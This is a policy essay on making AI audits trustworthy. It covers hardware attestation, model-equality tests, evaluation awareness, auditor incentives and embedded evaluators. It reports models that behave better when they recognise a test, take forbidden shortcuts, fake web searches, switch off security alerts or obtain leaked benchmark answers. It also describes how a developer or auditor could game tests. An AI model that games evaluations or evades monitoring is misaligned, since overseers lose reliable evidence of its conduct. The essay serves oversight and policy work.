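Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose to run both the test and the customer's service on sealed hardware. This is a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. The procedure works as follows:

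1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The sealed hardware starts from a published software image and creates encryption keys. Its chip signs a statement of which image is running, and the developer and auditor check the signature before they hand over anything.
3. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the sealed hardware can open them. The developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the model.
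4. The hardware runs the test and computes hashes of the model, the code and the questions. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the original.
5. The hardware signs a record that ties these hashes to the result, and the record goes into a public log.
6. When a customer uses the model, sealed hardware compares the hash of the loaded model with the record and stops if they differ. The customer gets a signed record with each answer and can show it to a regulator.

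The signed record is an attestation, cryptographic proof that a particular model, code and test set produced a reported result. A developer that scored 91 with one model could not secretly serve a cheaper one, because the hash would not match. Attestation also prevents honest mistakes, such as installing last month's version.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the sealed hardware, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. Their headline figure of 21.7 is the cost of an ordinary processor relative to a graphics processor, and sealing roughly doubled that. The sealed hardware produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor.

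At these rates, 1,000 scenarios of 1,000 tokens each would cost $58 instead of $1.20, and take six days instead of an hour and a half. If each scenario were an agent session of 100,000 tokens, the test would cost $5,800 and occupy one machine for more than 20 months. That price is small beside a $1 million audit, and a regulator could shorten the test by using many machines at once. Schnabl and colleagues also expect newer sealed graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times. Model size is a harder problem, because the most capable models run on many graphics processors together, which the sealed versions did not support when Schnabl and colleagues wrote.

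The prototype could fit only a compressed copy of the model. That copy scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a graphics processor, though some other settings also differed. An attestation can prove that a compressed copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. If the pass mark is 90, a 7.5-point difference could easily decide whether a system passes.

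Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack such chips. The parties can repeat the test on chips from different makers, but then a flaw in any one of them could expose the model or the questions. The proposed record covers the model and the test, so a regulator would have to require hashes of the system prompt, tools and filters as well. The test itself may also be bad, and its result would still get a valid signature, as would have happened with the faulty code that gave a stereotyping model a score of 0.99 for fairness.

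### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Even without sealed hardware, an auditor can check a served model by comparing its answers with those of a reference copy. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave both the same prompts and tested whether their answers differed by more than chance would explain. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their best test detected a typical alteration, such as compression, about 77% of the time. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models, 11 differed from the reference. Some of those companies were probably just saving money, but their customers were not getting the model that Meta had tested.

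Later methods need fewer answers:

- Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take one answer per prompt from the service and several from the reference, then check whether the served answers rank where they should among the others.
- *API-TAIL* (2026) also uses one served answer per prompt, but calculates how likely the claimed model was to write it, so the auditor doesn't have to generate reference answers for each prompt.
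- *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from answers one token long. Models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own favourite numbers.

Some of these checks can miss cheating or wrongly implicate an honest company. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that Gao's test rarely detected compression in smaller models. When a company substituted another model for only 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance, even on larger models. They also saw large differences between copies of the same model on different serving software, so an inspector could accuse a company of cheating when it had only updated its servers.

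The auditor also needs a trustworthy reference copy. Anyone can download Llama, but for a closed model the developer would have to deposit a copy with the regulator or a third party. Even then, a mismatch only shows that something changed, not that the system became less safe, so it should lead to a request for records and a new test rather than a fine.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen passed a binding test for years with cars that didn't meet the standard on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of equipping about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test from the way the car was driven. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and weakened them afterwards. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen then said that about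 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

All six parts of a binding score were in place, and the cars would have passed the laboratory test however often it was repeated. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, who weren't looking for fraud, used portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on real roads. Two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit on the road but passed in a California state laboratory. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the truth after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its new models. The European Union later added a road test to its approval procedure.

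An AI developer could write similar software, such as a stricter filter for requests from known auditors. Attestation and tests from anonymous accounts would make that harder. But a model can also behave differently in tests than in use without anyone at the company planning it, because it may learn to distinguish tests from real work.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked which were tests. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study measured how well models can identify tests when asked, and researchers now also measure how often models notice a test while taking it.

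Researchers measure whether models recognize tests, and whether this changes their behavior, in several ways whose results aren't interchangeable. Williams and colleagues gave complete sessions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives their rates. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity during the automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness was connected to something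 the model chose to do, and cheema quotes the share of sessions that reached it in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

| Measured by | What counted as awareness | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | A copy of GPT-5.2 classified the session as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests | 0.018% |
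| Hsu and Arnesen | The model wrote that it was in a test | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness to a choice | 43% | – |

On Anthropic's measure, the earlier Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 scored 36%, 35% and 32%. OpenAI also reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that an outside laboratory saw awareness in Chinese models rise from almost none to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Rates also depend on the test. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which used different scenarios, models very rarely wrote that they suspected they were being tested.

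A model that writes nothing about a test may still have recognised it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of being tested, and Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company thinks models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. The evaluator had decided that its tests were too unreliable to use.

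### Whether awareness changes the score

A model's score would still be valid if the model recognised every test but behaved as it does in ordinary use. Some experiments suggest, however, that recognising a test does improve scores. When Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it showed less awareness of being tested, the model was more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. Such alterations can have side effects, so the change in awareness may not explain the whole difference.

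*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler experiment, which added one line to a tempting task, stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a regulator with a maximum of 10% would have passed Fable 5.2 only if the test included that line.

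Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. Their test measured whether an agent heeds warnings it encounters while working. All six models did worse in the test than in comparable real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' beliefs about what was being tested mattered most. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting planted instructions, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. Telling models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them a right or wrong purpose shifted the results strongly. The test matched real situations only approximately, but a developer that failed such a test could fairly complain about the result.

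So a regulator can't simply deduct a few points for awareness. Anthropic hasn't published an appropriate correction for its newest model. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour in either direction.

A model could also reach the pass mark just by getting better at recognising tests. Suppose a hypothetical model behaves properly in 96% of the scenarios it recognises as tests and in 80% of all other situations. If it recognises half of the test scenarios, it scores 88 and fails. A later version that recognises 65% of them but is otherwise unchanged scores 90.4 and passes. In the hospital, both versions suspect a test only 5% of the time, so both behave properly in about 81% of cases.

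### Training towards the test

A developer that needs 90 on a named test will train its model until it gets 90. This is partly what the rule is for. If the model learns to protect patients' records in general, its conduct improves along with its score. This becomes a problem when training improves the model's answers to test-like scenarios more than its conduct elsewhere. The developer may have trained it on leaked questions, which is cheating. But it may also have written thousands of practice scenarios in the same style, or built several versions and released the one with the best score, which many engineers would call ordinary development.

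All of this can happen without the model recognising a test, because it can have learned good answers to a narrow range of situations, as a student can memorise past papers. In deception by the model, the model behaves differently because it believes that someone is testing it, and the developer may not know. New questions in the old style help to expose memorised answers, but a model that recognises tests can pass those too. The auditor will see the difference in its behaviour only in scenarios that look like ordinary work.

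Training may teach a model what tests look like. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic looked inside Sonnet 4.5 for features that had become more prominent during alignment training, and found that many of them were associated with fake or suspicious content. A developer that trains its model on artificial scenarios may be unintentionally teaching it to behave well whenever a scenario looks artificial.

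This makes the Volkswagen case an imperfect guide for a legislator. Volkswagen engineers wrote the software, and investigators could look for the people who had ordered it. If a rule on AI required proof that someone intended the gap between test results and conduct in use, most gaps would go uncorrected. A licence could instead provide that a pass lapses whenever conduct in use is worse than the test result by a stated margin. Intent would then matter only in deciding the penalty.

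### Secret and changing questions

The easiest protection against training towards the test is to keep the questions from the developer. Answers to public questions leak quickly. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a benchmark of finding obscure information online, had appeared on the open web in academic papers and blog posts. When Anthropic ran the benchmark on Claude Opus 4.6, the model sometimes identified the test and obtained the answers.

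If the test questions are secret, the developer can't contest them, so the regulator would have to reveal them after each test and write new ones for the next. The developer can also collect the questions from its own server logs while the test is running, unless the auditor uses sealed hardware. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognising a test. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 identified OpenAI's private tests almost as reliably as the public ones, mostly from obvious features such as an exam-style format.

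### Tests built from real use

Williams and colleagues tried to remove those clues by using real conversations. They took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed it, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated sessions as tests, about the same share as for real use.

The method also predicts how often a model will misbehave after release, and OpenAI checked these predictions against the real rates. When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no more accurate than assuming the rates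 would stay the same as the previous model's.

In the worst error, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers. The real rate was 35.2. If a licence had allowed 20 per 100,000, the model would have passed before release and been in breach soon afterwards. They attribute the error mainly to technical differences between the simulation and the real service, which they say they have since addressed. Agents are harder to simulate because the simulation has to imitate every file and website they use, and an inconsistency can reveal that the scenario is artificial.

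Independent auditors also lack real conversations to test with, because privacy usually prevents developers from sharing them with outsiders, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead. Predictions based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to warn an auditor of a problem but too rough to distinguish a score of 88 from one of 90. An auditor could draw the sample on the developer's premises, which would protect users' privacy and stop the developer from choosing the easy conversations.

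### Monitoring after release

A regulator can also measure how the model behaves in use, much as the researchers in West Virginia did with cars. The developer would apply the same judge to real sessions and to the test, and an auditor would compare the two rates. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track this gap.

Such monitoring could easily miss the hospitals. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers and everyone who reaches the models through other companies' software. Under some business contracts, Anthropic keeps none of the customer's data. Anthropic is trying out a version of its misuse monitoring that runs on the customer's own computers. A licence could build on that by requiring hospitals to report only the number of sessions and violations. People would still have to check a sample of the judge's decisions, and a hospital might not want to pay for that.

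For the gravest harms, monitoring comes too late to replace tests before release.

### Incident records

Incident records show which situations the test left out. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model for long tasks after several incidents and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving the model's results on those tests also made the model safer in use, which is rare evidence that a better score meant better conduct. Records need enough detail for someone to rebuild the situation. In one incident Infobae describes, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent applied the instruction to security alerts as well and switched them off. A record containing only "alerts disabled" would not have helped a test writer much.

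Reported incidents can show that a good score deserves less confidence, even though they can't establish how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after its models' misconduct in cybersecurity evaluations came to light. A developer that expects every report to lead to a retest will be tempted to report less, so the penalty for hiding an incident has to be larger than the cost of retesting.

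## Who audits, who pays, and who checks the auditors

An auditor who discovers that a developer's alignment score of 91 should be 88 must also be willing to report it. In most AI evaluations today, the developer chooses the outside testers, controls what they can see and sometimes pays them. A developer that dislikes one auditor's findings can choose a different auditor next time.

### Why an auditor might go easy on a developer

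Suppose an auditing firm earns $1 million a year from each of the five or so frontier developers. If it reports the 88 and the developer switches to a competitor, the firm loses a fifth of its income. That risk can affect the firm's work even if nobody offers a bribe. Many findings depend on judgement, such as whether 34 missing sessions were a rehearsal or deleted failures, and a firm that wants to keep its client can give the developer the benefit of the doubt each time.

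Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind the state's new register of AI auditors, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her and also cites Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. Siegel-Singh compares AI evaluation to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed.

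Removing the fee doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because even an evaluator funded by donations can't examine a company that refuses it access. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it does take free access and computing credits. Still, one of its staff, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

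### A randomised trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a trial of a different system.

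The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers picked about half of them at random for new rules, and the rest carried on as before. The new rules changed four things:

1. The plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned them at random.
2. A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
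4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, but the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than character or skill.

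Plants under the new rules also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Because the trial introduced the changes as a package, it can't show how much each one contributed.

### What would carry over to AI

Paying auditors centrally would be the easiest part to copy. If a serious audit costs $1 million, a levy on five developers, each audited once a year, has to raise $5 million a year plus the cost of checking the auditors.

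Assigning auditors at random is harder, because few organisations can audit a frontier developer and their specialities differ. A developer may also have a legitimate reason to reject an auditor, such as a conflict of interest. A regulator could keep a list of qualified firms, draw one at random for each audit, and let the developer object only on stated grounds. Even with only three firms on the list, the developer could guess which might be drawn but could not reward a lenient one by hiring it again.

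Re-measurement should work well for scores. Just as an engineer can measure the same chimney again, a second team can rerun a test of 1,000 scenarios if the developer has preserved the model. The results will differ a little even if everyone is honest. If a model's true score is 88 and each team draws its own scenarios, the two scores will be more than 2.8 points apart about one time in twenty. A 91 followed by an 88 therefore justifies questions but doesn't prove that the first report was false. If an auditor's scores exceed the second team's by an average of three points over five audits, chance is not a credible explanation.

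Other parts of an AI audit can't be rechecked this way. Two competent teams could search the same model for a hidden objective and honestly reach different conclusions, or disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate. Planting faults for auditors to find would at least test how well they search. When auditors judge whether a framework is adequate, the regulator might have to settle for checking that they examined the relevant evidence.

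Gujarat also had numerical limits and a regulator that could shut down a plant, both of which most AI regimes lack. The plants presumably reduced their emissions because honest readings could lead to penalties. If an AI developer had no minimum score to meet, the same reform would make its score more accurate but give it much less reason to improve.

### Inspecting the auditors of public companies

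American public companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors' work. Fees on public companies and brokers fund the board. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least once every three years.

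The inspectors found a serious deficiency in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest American firms, the rates were 26% and 20%. Such a deficiency means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors deliberately choose many audits that look risky.

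Even so, these firms have detailed standards and decades of practice, and they know that inspectors will come. AI auditors have little of this, so a regulator should expect much of their early work to fall short and should budget for checking it.

The inspectors also need protection from the firms they inspect. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some of its partners then revised the files for those audits. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. An AI regulator that rechecks a sample of audits would have to keep the sample secret and restrict how soon its staff can join the firms they check.

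### Audits of large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act has the closest existing equivalent to a mandatory AI audit. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must commission and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor may not take a fee that depends on the result, may not have sold related consulting to the company in the previous 12 months, and must step down after ten consecutive years.

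The first reports came out in late 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, the consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist, audited Wikipedia. EY also audits the accounts of Meta and of Google's parent company. The rules allow this, but it gives EY more business to protect than the platform audits alone.

For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Most of the first opinions on individual duties were positive, but some were negative. A platform whose report is not fully positive has a month to state what it will do about the recommendations or justify not following them.

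In several audit reports, the auditor gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, although these were the duties on which outsiders most needed an independent view. Other duties depend on words such as "timely" or "reasonable", for which the law gives no benchmark, so auditors often checked whether the platform had met its own definitions. An AI auditor would be in the same position if the law required "acceptable" conduct and let the developer define it.

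### The evaluators in late 2026

The organisations that examine frontier AI models are far smaller than the companies they examine. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative. To send a team of three to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, it had to borrow a contractor from another organisation. Transluce is also a nonprofit laboratory. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models scheme against their developers. It also offers a monitoring product, so some of its potential customers may be companies it evaluates.

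AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on standards and policy and does not conduct audits itself. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI and was the lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January towards the $13 million it needed for 14 staff over two years. Its donors include a specialist AI insurer, current and former non-executive employees of AI companies, and Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier. Some of these donors would benefit if audits became common, though this does not show that AVERI's proposals are biased.

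More funding would not quickly solve the shortage of auditors. Kahn reports that few people have both the technical and governance skills needed, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away. Brundage suggests mixed teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity firms, safety nonprofits and universities.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

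There is a good case for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also do damage while a company uses it internally, and the danger depends partly on how the company monitors it.

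Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes this as the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may also publish freely, while those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic compares METR's position to that of inspectors permanently stationed in large banks by regulators. The comparison is somewhat generous to the arrangement, because a bank can't dismiss its inspectors.

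OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Two of them have published fairly detailed terms, which look quite different from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people; no end date announced | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Comparable to Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
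| Who decides on more access | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Special limit | – | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say | May not publish results on internal-only models |

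The limit on Transluce could keep the most important findings from the public. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal-only model. If Transluce discovered a similar problem in such a model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the full report, but not the public. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses this limit. It also states that the access is not comparable to an employee's, that Transluce takes no payment and that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI declined.

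Interviews are less useful to Apollo because of a limit on what it can publish. If an engineer tells Apollo that staff routinely tick the box for a passing score before the test has finished, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo proves it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. An auditor would find it hard to tell these motives apart, since a damaging log may also be confidential.

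The other two agreements are either less like audits or less settled. METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and may set its own priorities within it. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this is narrower than what METR proposed, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026). Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

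Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but thinks they don't fulfil Altman's promise, and the published terms support both views.

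### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR has already shown that an evaluator can contradict the company it reviews. In November it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

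But outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. This work began before the October arrangement, under terms that let Anthropic redact anything non-public. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

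Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would show competitors how to do the same and make the danger worse. This is a reasonable argument against telling the public, but a much weaker one against telling a regulator that is bound to secrecy and needs the evidence to build a case.

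### California's register of auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors through AB 1405, the companion law to SB 813. From 1 January 2029, nobody in the state may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The agency must open the register in 2027.

Mondaq's legal guide sets out the main rules:

- An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
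- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.
- It must keep every audit report and the supporting documents for at least ten years.
- Each report must describe the scope, results and limitations of the audit, and how the company should fix any deficiencies.

The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. If a model causes harm in 2033, an investigator could open the file from 2029 and see what the auditor knew.

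But AB 1405 lets the developer keep choosing and paying its auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A firm that earned 80% of its income from one developer would seem to have an interest that impairs its objectivity, but the agency will have to decide how much dependence is too much. The law also doesn't provide for anyone to repeat an auditor's measurements.

### The recommendations of November 2026

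On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. It brought forward the laws' deadlines and asked for advice on stronger measures, including auditors stationed inside frontier companies and a verified way to shut a model down. The agency drew on four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier proposed a market of private regulators licensed by the government.

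The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes making independent verification compulsory for large developers. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set baseline standards and licensed verification organisations would turn them into tests. They would assess developers continuously and give the regulator their findings without redactions. Giving the regulator unredacted findings would remove the main weakness of the METR reports.

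The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lacked independence or expertise. The report also recommends that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers would no longer hire their own. This comes closer to the Gujarat reform than any other proposal, but developers appear to still pay the fees, since the plan would add a surcharge to those fees to fund a public computing service. Another proposal would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may be more willing than current staff to tell an auditor where to look.

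None of this is law. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### How a bounty can ruin the market for audits

If developers no longer pay the auditors, someone has to decide what the public pays them for. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a game-theoretic model to show how paying auditors for the faults they find can backfire.

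The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example, while a poor one never does. Without public money, a good auditor loses 1 unit and a poor one breaks even. The government can't tell them apart, but companies know which kind they face before deciding whether to develop their systems safely.

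Under what Bova calls "adversarial incentives", the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. Under "vigilant incentives", it pays every auditor and takes the money back if an unsafe company slips through. With a payment of 1.2 units, the auditors earn:

| How companies behave | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Vigilant: good auditor | Vigilant: poor auditor |
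|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. A good auditor deters companies from cutting corners, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. It then stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty doesn't help, because it would attract good auditors while companies were unsafe, but the auditors would stop earning it as soon as the companies noticed them and changed their behavior. Under vigilant incentives, a good auditor keeps the payment because it missed nothing.

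The auditors and companies in the model learn by imitating more successful peers. In the long run, hardly any auditors invest under the bounty, while many do under vigilant incentives. Some still don't because, as the table shows, a poor auditor collects 1.2 units for doing nothing if companies are safe whatever happens.

Several assumptions limit what a legislator can take from this. In the model, audits are mandatory and no auditor cares about reputation or about safety for its own sake. The benefits also shrink when only about ten companies compete, and frontier AI has fewer companies than that. Most importantly, the government has to discover the misconduct that an auditor missed. Bova expects it to do this by monitoring incidents, but an AI system with a hidden fault might cause no incident for years, or might cause a catastrophic one.

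Re-measurement, as in Gujarat, would give the government that information sooner. Suppose an auditor can save $400,000 by skipping the difficult parts of a $1 million audit, but forfeits the whole fee if a second team notices. If the regulator rechecks one audit in five and always notices skipped work, the auditor's expected loss is $200,000, so skipping the work is still profitable. Rechecking half of the audits raises the expected loss to $500,000, which is more than the auditor would save. The regulator can afford to recheck that many because there are so few frontier developers.

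### Private firms, licensed firms or government inspectors

One advantage of a private market is that it more or less exists already. Different firms can try different methods, and a customer who distrusts one firm can consult another. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to keep this variety by admitting several groups, to give them the same access as their own safety staff, and to leave them full editorial control. But if developers can pick among the groups, the most agreeable ones will tend to get the work.

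A licence gives the state a way to remove a bad auditor. The FRONTIER Act and the Californian recommendations both take this approach. In a September paper, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warned of "regulatory moats" and of capture, in which a regulator or auditor comes to serve the industry it oversees. The paper, summarised in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), also notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

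The cost of a serious audit could plausibly protect large developers by keeping small rivals out of the market, but a revenue threshold largely solves that problem. Regulatory capture is harder to prevent, because most of the people who know enough to write the licensing criteria come from the developers, the evaluators or the groups that hope to win licences, all of which have an interest in the result.

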